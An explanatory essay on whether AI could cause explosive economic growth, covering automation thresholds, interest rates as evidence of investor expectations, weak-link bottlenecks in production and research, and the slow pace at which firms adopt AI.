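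Output would lag far behind AI in the six-year case. With 5% automation outside software, a 1% larger AI workforce raises output by only 0.53 × 0.05 + 0.05, or about 0.077%, so an AI workforce a million times larger would not quite triple output. With 20% automation in every sector, the same workforce would raise output about 70-fold. How much of the economy AI can automate therefore matters more for output than how quickly AI improves, though the speed of AI research largely determines the timing.

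### What the simulations assume

The simulations assume that all the automation happens at once. The years in the table therefore start when the stated share of tasks is already automated, and leave out the time firms would take to reorganise as automation spread. The share includes only tasks that AI takes over entirely. If AI instead helped people do 13% of their tasks somewhat faster, people would still limit how much of that work got done, and the loop would be weaker than the model assumes.

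Davidson and colleagues' baseline model has no bottlenecks, because it assumes that large amounts of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Even modest automation therefore continues to raise output, however scarce human work becomes. They agree that this is a serious simplification, but argue that automating new tasks fast enough could make growth explosive even with bottlenecks.

The threshold also depends heavily on chips continuing to improve as they have. If the return to chip research were 2.5 instead of 5, the share of every sector that AI would have to automate would rise from 13% to 20%. The return of 1 for software comes from studies of chess engines and computer vision, and estimates for AI software in general are mostly higher. A higher return would make the software scenarios more explosive, but it would have little effect on the uniform automation scenario, where chip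 research provides most of the feedback.

The assumed investment rates are also generous. The simulations use rates of 41% and 25% of output, while the United States now invests roughly a fifth. Reaching 41% would require households to give up a large part of their current consumption, or foreign lenders to finance the extra investment.

The investment rate changes the date of the singularity, but as long as it stays constant, it does not affect the condition for one. That condition depends only on the labour share, the returns to research and the automated shares. The 13% threshold is therefore more robust than the estimates of six or sixteen years, though it would no longer hold if tasks could not stand in for each other.

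One of the four economists, Anton Korinek, now heads research on the economics of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this work at the University of Virginia.

### What a singularity date means for a real economy

Something the model leaves out, such as electricity, land or the time needed to build a factory, would stop growth from following the equations all the way to the singularity date. The date is therefore more useful as a measure of how strong the feedback is than as a forecast. If it is a few years away, nothing in the model would stop growth before it became very fast. If it is many decades away, as Davidson and colleagues say it can be when feedback is only just above the threshold, other changes would probably matter more.

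Suppose growth is hyperbolic, output grows by 2% a year today and the singularity is 16 years away. The growth rate is then 0.32 divided by the number of years left. After ten years, growth would be about 5% and output only 37% higher than at the start. Growth would reach 30% about one year before the singularity, when output would be some 2.4 times its starting level. The model of Davidson and colleagues would not follow this path exactly, because the sudden automation at its start raises growth immediately. But the example shows that a hyperbolic economy can look ordinary for most of its history, and that ten years of slightly improving statistics would not distinguish it from a normal technology boom.

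If growth approached a singularity, people would experience the abrupt change in the last few years, when the economy grew too fast for firms, workers and governments to respond. The earlier years would be the time to prepare, if anyone could recognise them. Investors have a reason to try to identify them, because the prices of long-term bonds depend on what investors expect to happen many years ahead.

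### Saving as a limit

Every extra AI worker and robot needs someone to give up consumption to pay for it. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have little reason to do so. They would rather borrow against their future income, and borrowers then have to offer savers a higher return. The Ramsey rule, a standard result in growth theory, gives the return that savers would require:

R = ρ + γg

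In the equation r = ρ + γg, r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. ρ is impatience, the return people want for delaying consumption even if their income does not change. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, growth of 15% gives 16%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists usually put γ between 0.5 and 5, and at γ = 2, growth of 15% would give a rate of 31%.

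Whether saving would stop the explosion depends on whether AI investment could pay the return savers require. Suppose an economy grows by 15% a year, invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Its capital is then worth 1.25 years of output. If owners of capital receive 40% of income, their return is 32% a year, or 27% after wear. Savers with γ = 1 require only 16%, so they would be willing to invest 25% of output. Savers with γ = 2 require 31%, so they would consume more and invest less, and growth would slow. Automation loosens this limit over time because it shifts income towards the owners of capital and raises their return.

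Davidson and colleagues fix the investment rate in their simulations, so this limit does not appear there. In Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, investors instead choose how much to save and spend on computing, and very rapid building costs more. Both features slow the loop through output and investment, but neither breaks it, because investors still finance investment if the returns are high enough.

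### What interest rates show about investors' expectations

The same rule can be used in reverse, to infer investors' expectations from interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that long-term real interest rates should already be high if investors expect explosive growth soon. (Basil Halperin is also one of the four economists behind the explosion condition.) They also argue that fear of extinction should raise rates, since people who doubt they will survive have less reason to save. High rates could therefore reflect either expectation, but low rates would suggest that investors expect neither. Share prices are a poorer guide, because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

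Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument in January 2023, noting that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They wrote that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were greatly underestimating how soon it would come.

They also tested the link between growth and interest rates. They used growth and inflation forecasts from 89 countries, and yields on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. These bonds pay a return on top of inflation, so their yields show the real rate directly. Countries and periods with higher expected growth tended to have higher real rates, and faster growth followed years with high ten-year rates. The data support the direction of the link but give little evidence of its size when growth is explosive, because they cover only a few decades, in overlapping ten-year periods,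 and growth never came near 15%.

Rates have risen since 2023. On 23 November 2026, US inflation-linked government bonds yielded 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a market report on the German site Aktiencheck. The ten-year yield had risen by about one percentage point in a year. At an auction on 19 November it reached 2.903%, the highest since July 2002, according to Aktiencheck's *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026). With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, a thirty-year yield of 3.19% corresponds to growth of about 2.2% a year, which is close to the historical average and far below 15%.

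A bond yield averages over all the futures that investors think possible, so a modest chance of explosive growth would be hard to detect in it. Suppose the ten-year real yield would be 1.8% if nobody expected an explosion, and that an explosion would mean 15% growth and 16% interest rates in the last five of the ten years. A 10% chance of an explosion would then add only about half a percentage point to the yield, and a chance of nearly 20% would add a full point. Today's yields are strong evidence that investors as a group do not expect explosive growth within ten years, but a small minority of investors could still expect it, or investors in general could give it a small probability.

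The past year's rise in real yields has more ordinary explanations. US inflation was 3.8% in October, and markets expected the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its interest rate in December. Ten-year real yields rose while the ten-year inflation that markets expected fell to 2.15%. Expectations of faster productivity growth could produce that combination, but so could investors' confidence that the central bank will bring inflation down. Long-term yields not adjusted for inflation rose less. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026) put the increase for thirty-year bonds at 0.62 percentage points over the year.

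In an interview recorded in March 2026, Basil Halperin discussed why interest rates did not yet reflect the growth that Silicon Valley expects from AI (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

### Bond prices on the days when AI improves

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how yields moved after 30 releases of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Under the Ramsey rule, good news about AI should instead raise yields.

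Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date closer and did not change significantly around the other 13. The pattern held when they dropped any single release. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release, it was also still significant after they corrected for testing many bonds at once. Across all 30 releases, the result in the wider window of 30 days was no longer significant after that correction.

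A simple model of saving implies that the average AI release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to about 1.5 points, which would wipe out most of the growth people normally expect. Investors are unlikely to have concluded from three years of better AI that the economy would nearly stop growing. Andrews and Farboodi also find this interpretation hard to accept and look for others.

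In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) asked the same question about a longer trend, the rise in the natural rate of interest. This is the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks have passed, and it has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. They added up how much four market-based estimates of the rate moved in the three days around each AI release. The estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total, so AI news cannot account for the rise. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of it, and the days around Federal Reserve meetings explained none. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Their data end in 2025, so they do not cover the latest rise.

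Federal Reserve officials also disagree about how AI should affect interest rates. Michael Barr raised his estimate of the natural rate in 2025 because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, argues that AI lowers costs and inflation, which would let the Fed keep rates lower for longer.

### Why growth might not raise rates

The Ramsey rule concerns the consumption of the people who buy bonds. If AI enriched the owners of AI companies while bondholders' wages fell, bondholders would expect to be poorer, save more and push yields down even as the economy grew. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model of this in 2026, which Andrews and Farboodi discuss as one explanation for their results. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a case where rates rise instead. Households compete for wealth because it determines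 how much AI labour they will control, and one-year rates rise to 10–16% before the AI arrives, compared with about 3% without that competition. Yields today show no sign of such competition. In these two models, the effect of AI on interest rates depends on who expects to gain from it.

Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their makers can run, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. One possible explanation is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the comparison rests on few releases, and open models differ from closed ones in other ways too.

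Another explanation is that growth makes US government debt safer. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron make this argument in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises by much more than government spending, since most spending depends on the number of pensioners or annual decisions by Congress. They calculate that 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year would add about $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. An extra 0.5 points a year would leave the debt at about 124% of national income by 2055 instead of 172%. Investors might then accept lower yields because they expect growth, as long as Congress did not use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the price of insurance against a US default, but it hardly moved around AI releases.

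Chow and colleagues themselves describe several cases in which expected growth would not raise interest rates. If people care only about consuming more than their neighbours, growth that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. New goods can have the same effect, because even rich people would value extra money in a future with treatments or experiences that do not exist today. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the related point that "economic growth" can take different forms.

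Uncertainty also lowers rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In the standard formula, the real rate falls by half of γ² times the variance of consumption growth. With γ at 2 and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the rate falls by two points. For yields to stay at 3% while investors expected 15% growth, however, the standard deviation would have to be about 37 points, which means investors would have to see a large chance of severe collapse alongside the boom. Uncertainty could therefore make bond yields a less precise guide to expected growth, but it probably could not keep them low if investors expected explosive growth. Unequal gains could, because if the people who buy bonds expect no benefit, they expect no growth in their own consumption, and the formula gives a rate close to ρ.

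Technology companies' spending suggests higher expected growth than bond yields do. In a 2026 study cited by Andrews and Farboodi, Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter used a model of investment to ask what growth would justify large US technology firms' spending on AI. Together with industry forecasts, that spending implies high expected growth of national output, with great uncertainty. Shareholders in those firms and buyers of government bonds may disagree, or both may be right if most of the gains go to the shareholders.

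## Why tasks that machines cannot do may hold growth back

The 13% threshold for explosive growth holds only if tasks can substitute for one another, and often they can't. Even unlimited software would not rewire a house, and a new medicine would still have to go through trials on patients. Many economists think such tasks will keep growth modest for a long time, however capable AI becomes.

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that when some industries become productive much faster than others, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending. Aghion and colleagues applied this to AI and found that growth can stay steady even with near-complete automation. The same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI produces the new ideas. Michael Kremer's related "O-ring" theory of 1993, named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, holds that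 one bad part can ruin a product whose other parts are perfect.

Economists now often use the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold everything else back. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly but needs a person to decide which one. Jones thinks AI may well speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

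### How one scarce task limits output

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task's output can stand in for another's. Economists usually write output as

Y = (a₁X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + aₙXₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where each X is the amount of one task done and each a is its weight. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the kind of equation behind the explosion condition. If σ is below 1, the exponent on each X is negative, so a task that becomes abundant drops out of the sum.

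The case σ = 0.5 is the easiest to follow, because the exponent is then −1. With two tasks of equal weight,

Y = 1 / (0.5/X₁ + 0.5/X₂)

One unit of each task gives an output of 1. If machines do an unlimited amount of the first task, 0.5/X₁ falls to zero and output rises to 2. It can't rise further until people do more of the second task.

The general result follows in the same way. Let s be the share of all spending that goes to the tasks that machines make infinitely abundant. If markets are competitive, s is also those tasks' share of the sum in brackets. Removing them leaves 1 − s of the sum, so with all other inputs fixed, output is multiplied by

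(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 38 |
| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | 512 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 | 512 billion |

The first two rows are cases from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only 1–2% richer if σ is 0.5 or less. One third is their rough figure for cognitive work's share of national income, which is half of the two thirds that goes to labour. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of an essay by Charles Jones, reports that output would rise by 19% if AI replaced half of all inputs. The formula gives the same result at σ = 0.2.

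At higher values of σ, the same automation produces a far larger economy. People who agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about σ can therefore expect levels of output that differ by a factor of hundreds.

The table also leaves out the effect of displaced workers moving to other tasks. If people did every task at first and then moved to the remaining ones as machines took over, the exponent would change from −σ/(1−σ) to −1/(1−σ). Freeing half of all tasks would then multiply output by 4 instead of 2 at σ = 0.5, and by 1,024 instead of 512 at σ = 0.9.

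At low values of σ, this movement of workers matters more than the automation itself. If σ were 0.3 and AI again made cognitive work infinitely abundant, output would rise by 19% if nobody changed jobs. It would rise by 48% if everyone who used to do cognitive work moved into other work, doubling the labour there. If buildings and machines then grew in proportion to output, output would end up 2.7 times as high. These are upper limits, because a displaced accountant will not immediately be as good an electrician or nurse as the people already doing those jobs.

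### Evidence on the size of σ

Nobody has directly measured σ between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, partly based on evidence of how easily machines replace workers across the economy. A review of many such estimates found an average of 0.3, while two recent studies found 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. These estimates should overstate σ because they include firms moving whole tasks from people to machines, whereas σ measures only how easily one task's output can replace another's. The range still matters because making half of all tasks free multiplies output by 1.35 at σ = 0.3 and by 5 at σ = 0.7.

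Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3%, although the amount of computing has grown enormously. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1, because spending on computing then falls relative to everything else as computing gets cheaper. If computing could easily have replaced other things, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share rose.

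This is good evidence about computers as firms have used them so far, but weaker evidence about AI, because machines' share of income depends on the number of tasks they do as well as on σ. If computers took over a large new range of work, their share could rise even with σ at 0.3.

### What automation did for past growth

Jones and Tonetti used the same equation to ask how much of past US growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving while people barely improve.

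To apply the model, they had to know which tasks machines had taken over and when, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature. For each industry, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as fitting windscreens in a car factory, and estimated how much of each task machines did in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

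If people concentrate on 1.7% fewer tasks each year and machines are good at the rest, then at σ = 0.3 output per worker grows by 1.7% ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year. The measured figure, adjusted for changes in the labour share, was 2.3%, so people getting better at the tasks themselves explains almost none of the growth. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible, since a graduate today with no computer is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

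They estimate that in private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. They also estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since 1950 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks that year, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. When machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the weak links soon limit growth, as the formula predicts.

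The 87% estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without new automation. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the evidence that automation drove most growth largely disappears. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

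### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti model a future in which automation leads to more automation. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas make machines better, firms automate more tasks, and the higher output pays for more research.

In one simulation, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen in private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and by 2060 people are 13% richer than without the acceleration. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, twice the long-run US rate, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

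The numbers have changed between versions. The January paper included only slower-growth scenarios, and Charles Jones presented new simulations to Stanford alumni in May 2026.

| Result | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum yearly gap between machines and people, all industries | 5 points | 3 points | – |
| Productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Essentially all | 87% | – |
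| Extra income by 2060 if the past continues | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040 if everything improves like computers | – | 9.6% | 13% |

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a still later version, which sets σ at 0.2 and keeps the 13%. Revisions of this size hardly affect the slow simulation, which gives mid-century growth of about 2.5% in every version, but they affect the fast simulation more.

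The two simulations differ in the strength of the feedback from output through research and back to output, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. As with the explosion condition, growth runs away if Φ is above 1. They give an approximation,

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is how fast people are assumed to improve, and 3% is the growth of total output. With x at 1.7%, Φ is about 1 (their exact figure is 0.95). With the computer industry's 4%, it is about 2. At σ = 0.3, the dividing line is an x of 1.75%, so the American economy since 1950 has sat almost exactly on it. Even at 0.95 the model's long-run growth rate is 19% a year, but the economy would take centuries to get near it.

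Objections to the model concern what it leaves out. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that a growth economist would have recognised every part of it ten years ago. The model assumes that a new idea improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies have strong reasons to aim research at whichever task is holding them back. It also has no separate feedback loop for AI, so ideas speed up research only by raising output first. AI laboratories are already using better AI models to do research before those models have had much effect on national output.

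Coey also suggests treating AI as digital workers, whose number can grow quickly, and allowing people and machines to share a task. The weak-link argument would still hold, since digital workers are another kind of machine that can take over tasks. But they would make x much larger and take over many kinds of office work at about the same time. This would also make history a poor guide, because past machines mostly did one thing each.

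Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them. Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of the two.

### How fast automation would have to be

Davidson and colleagues, who derived the 13% threshold, argue that explosive growth is still possible with σ below 1 if automation keeps advancing fast enough. Under the formula for freed labour, output per person grows by about x/(1 − σ) once machines are very good at the tasks they do. For growth of 30% a year at σ = 0.3, the tasks left to people must shrink by about 17% a year, ten times the historical pace. At σ = 0.5, they must shrink by 12% a year. If people do 19% of tasks now, as ChatGPT's estimates imply, ten years of shrinking at 17% a year would leave them with 3%.

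In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation needs to be only slightly faster than in the past for growth to eventually explode, but about ten times faster for growth to reach 30% within a decade or two.

If machines took over a constant 17% of the remaining tasks each year, growth would hold steady at 30%. For growth to keep accelerating, that percentage has to rise, which can happen even if machines take over the same number of tasks each year. Suppose that people do every task at first, and machines then take over 2% of the original total each year. Machines do their tasks in unlimited quantities, people move to the remaining tasks, and σ is 0.3.

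| Year | Tasks left to people | Output per person | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | |
| 25 | 50% | 2.7 | 4% |
| 40 | 20% | 10 | 9% |
| 45 | 10% | 27 | 22% |
| 49 | 2% | 270 | 78% |

In the first year, machines take over one fiftieth of what people do. In year 49 they take over half of what is left, and everyone who did those tasks can move to the other half. In year 50 machines take over the last tasks that limit output, and the equation goes to infinity. Engineers would have automated tasks at the same pace for fifty years, but most of the growth would come in the last ten.

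The last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest, so automation may slow. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for several decades: caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. If people always do some essential tasks, output in Jones and Tonetti's model stays finite and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, about 0.5% a year. If automation follows past patterns, this future and the one that ends in a singularity look the same for the next 75 years.

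But growth could be explosive for a while even if machines never learned to do some tasks. If people kept 5% of tasks forever, the formula with freed labour puts the ceiling on output at about 72 times that of an economy without machines. An economy starting without machines could grow by 30% a year for 16 years before reaching that ceiling. Today's economy is already partway there, so it could sustain that growth for less time.

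Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but still expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, almost entirely because of a different forecast for robots. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, while the slow simulation implies the 2040s or later. Once such robots exist, σ would no longer matter much, because the weak links would be things like energy rather than human labour, and robots can build power stations.

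This logic seems right, since growth in the model is slow because people are scarce and improve slowly. The 2030 date is much harder to defend. Part of the evidence is METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, which is based on computer work. Bayesian Investor assumes that the same trend will hold for physical tasks. Experiments with dexterous robot arms support the claim that better software can make up for clumsy hardware, but an arm that can do a few delicate jobs in a laboratory is still far from being able to do an electrician's work. Someone who accepts the 2030 date should expect explosive growth whatever value of σ they favour.

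### Weak links inside research

AI could speed up automation by inventing better machines, but research has weak links too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who worked with Aghion on the original model, treats a research project as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another (σ below 1). In his model, how much AI helps depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks slow the work.

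Suppose a laboratory with a fixed budget has AI that does half of its research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5. If AI became infinitely good at its half, the laboratory could spend its whole budget on the other half. Research would then go four times as fast as when people did everything. Further gains in AI's intelligence would not speed up research any more unless they let AI do more of the tasks.

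Jones also calculates that a 1% improvement in AI speeds up progress by 1% times the share of the research budget that goes to machines. If that share is 20%, doubling the machines' ability speeds up progress by at most 15%. The share then falls, because σ is below 1 and better machines make their tasks cheaper, so the next doubling adds less.

Fields differ a great deal in how much of their work machines can do. Much of the work in software can happen on a computer. A cancer drug needs tests in cells, animals and people, and AI that finds promising molecules in an afternoon does not shorten trials that may take years, unless it also finds a way to do without some of the testing. Jones describes a "double bottleneck" for the economy as a whole, in which new ideas must get past the weak links in research and then those in production. The missing AI loop in Jones and Tonetti's model is therefore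 less damaging than it first appears, at least outside software.

### Growth of 4–5% despite an explosion in capabilities

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise US productivity by only 0.71% in total over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts this with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches up to 18% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his figure over the decade. Acemoglu's estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because he counted the savings from AI on tasks that the evidence of the time suggested it could take over, and AI can now do far more.

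The economists Moll and Imas make a more recent case for modest growth in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They are "extremely bullish" on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline for advanced economies. They have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

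One argument starts with levels of income because growth rates may mislead people. Someone who expects to be twice as rich in 15 years is expecting average growth of 4.7% a year. Since growth would have to climb gradually from 2%, it would need to exceed 4.7% in the later years. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it is not evidence against rapid growth, because people's sense of a normal increase in income comes from a lifetime of growth at about 2%.

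Moll and Imas then concede the theory. A slightly extended textbook model, with ordinary-looking numbers, produces an explosion once machines replace labour, for the same reason as in the fully automated economy described earlier. Their objection is that it needs several things to hold together in the real world:

- Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
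- Someone has to be able to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
- AI must not cause cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value.
- AI has to automate research and cause an explosion in technology generally.

The second condition applies the weak-links argument to consumer spending. Total growth is an average of growth in each industry, weighted by spending. If software output doubles while software is 2% of spending, it adds about 2% to the total. If falling prices then cut software's share of spending to 1%, the next doubling adds only about 1%. Spending moves to messy jobs that are hard to automate, scarce land and materials, and services that people want from other people. Some of the benefit of cheap goods may never appear in measured output.

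The condition on cyberattacks is also linked to σ. Charles Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring forward its harms, because breaking one link can stop the whole chain. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do great damage long before AI had automated enough work to make everyone much richer. An abrupt fall in output is therefore easier to cause than an abrupt rise, and does not require full automation.

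Moll and Imas probably overstate their case in saying that all five conditions must hold, since a one-off gain can be enough if it comes quickly, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue. At σ = 0.5, the formula allows output to quadruple if AI makes half of all tasks free and people move to the others. Spread over ten years, that gain would mean growth of about 15% a year.

Many people in AI expect faster growth. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10–15% a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for the economy to double in the 2030s. Moll and Imas think that people who see their own work transformed assume that the rest of the economy will follow, and that some may have an interest in believing this or may be drawn to elegant models. They may be right, but people who watch AI from a distance can make the opposite mistake, and neither mistake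 is evidence of how fast automation will be.

Weak links alone do not hold growth to 4–5%. In the earlier example, with σ at 0.3, unlimited cognitive work eventually raises output 2.7 times even if machines take over no more physical tasks. Over 15 years, that would add nearly seven points to the usual 2% annual growth. Growth would stay at 4–5% only if AI took much longer than 15 years to spread through office work, AI fell well short of making cognitive work unlimited, or displaced workers and capital were slow to move into other industries. The forecast therefore depends less on σ than on the first condition in the list, how quickly automation reaches the whole economy.

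## How fast firms and governments let AI take over work

How quickly automation spreads depends on what AI can do and on what firms, customers and governments let it do. Cunningham and colleagues define AI research as automatable once AI can do it as well and as cheaply as people, even if laboratories still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. They also think politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI, even if the feedback loop in AI research speeds up.

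### From a capable model to changed output

Buying AI is now easier for firms than reorganising work around it. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow at most firms, consisting mainly of subscriptions. A subscription gives staff a new tool but does not change who does which job or how many people a department needs.

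A firm has to redesign work before AI can take it over. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) found in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that many American firms using AI in the early years of adoption had trained staff, developed new workflows and bought cloud services. The most common reason for not using AI was that managers thought it did not apply to their business.

Someone then has to check AI's work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of checking it, so checking will limit growth more than intelligence does. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to draft a contract and two hours to check one that AI has drafted. A lawyer who only checks can handle five times as many contracts, however fast or cheap the model is. The limit hardly applies where a computer can do the checking, as with much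 software.

Firms can also skip checking AI agents' work, and Catalini expects many to do so because the agents can meet visible targets such as speed and volume without it. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), he calls the result a "hollow economy", in which AI uses real resources while the quality of its output declines. Adoption would then be fast, but much of the extra output would be worth little.

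Liability slows adoption because someone has to answer for mistakes. If an AI system recommends the wrong dose, the patient may sue the hospital or the company that sold the system, so both will want to know the likely cost before the system is widely used. Licensing laws also reserve some work for people. In most countries only a qualified person may prescribe certain medicines or represent someone else in court, however good the AI is. A firm can have AI prepare the work and a licensed person sign it, but then that person's time limits how much the firm can do.

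Many firms lack the internal controls that lawyers and regulators may ask for. In a Morgan Stanley survey of 200 executives, only 41% said that their company had fully set up formal testing of its AI models, according to Business Today's *AI could deliver double digit productivity gains*. The executives named regulatory complexity more often than any other obstacle to managing AI risks.

### How long electricity and computers took

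Thomas Edison's company opened its first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machines in American factories, and did not pass half until about 1920. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained the delay in a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept the old layout of gears and belts, which brought little benefit. They took about 40 years to learn to send power wherever they needed it and to arrange the factory around the assembly line. They also had to train, hire and manage workers differently.

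Computers took less time. Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the microprocessor, and slowed again about a decade later.

Two cases are too few to show how long AI will take. AI also differs from both because most users need little new equipment. Baslandze and colleagues found that the typical firm adopting AI was adding little capital per worker, unlike in earlier waves of technology. Needing little equipment makes it easy to start using AI, but the low investment also fits their finding that most firms have done little more than start.

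### How far adoption has got

The broadest evidence comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It ran between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through central banks' existing panels. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone and do not pay them, which keeps out the impostors common in paid online surveys. Executives on these two panels have also forecast their own firms' sales and staffing fairly accurately in the past.

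Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said that it had not affected sales per employee. On average, they thought it had raised productivity by a total of 0.29% over that period. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by a further 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and reduce jobs by 0.7%. American executives were the most optimistic, but they expected a productivity gain of only 2.3%.

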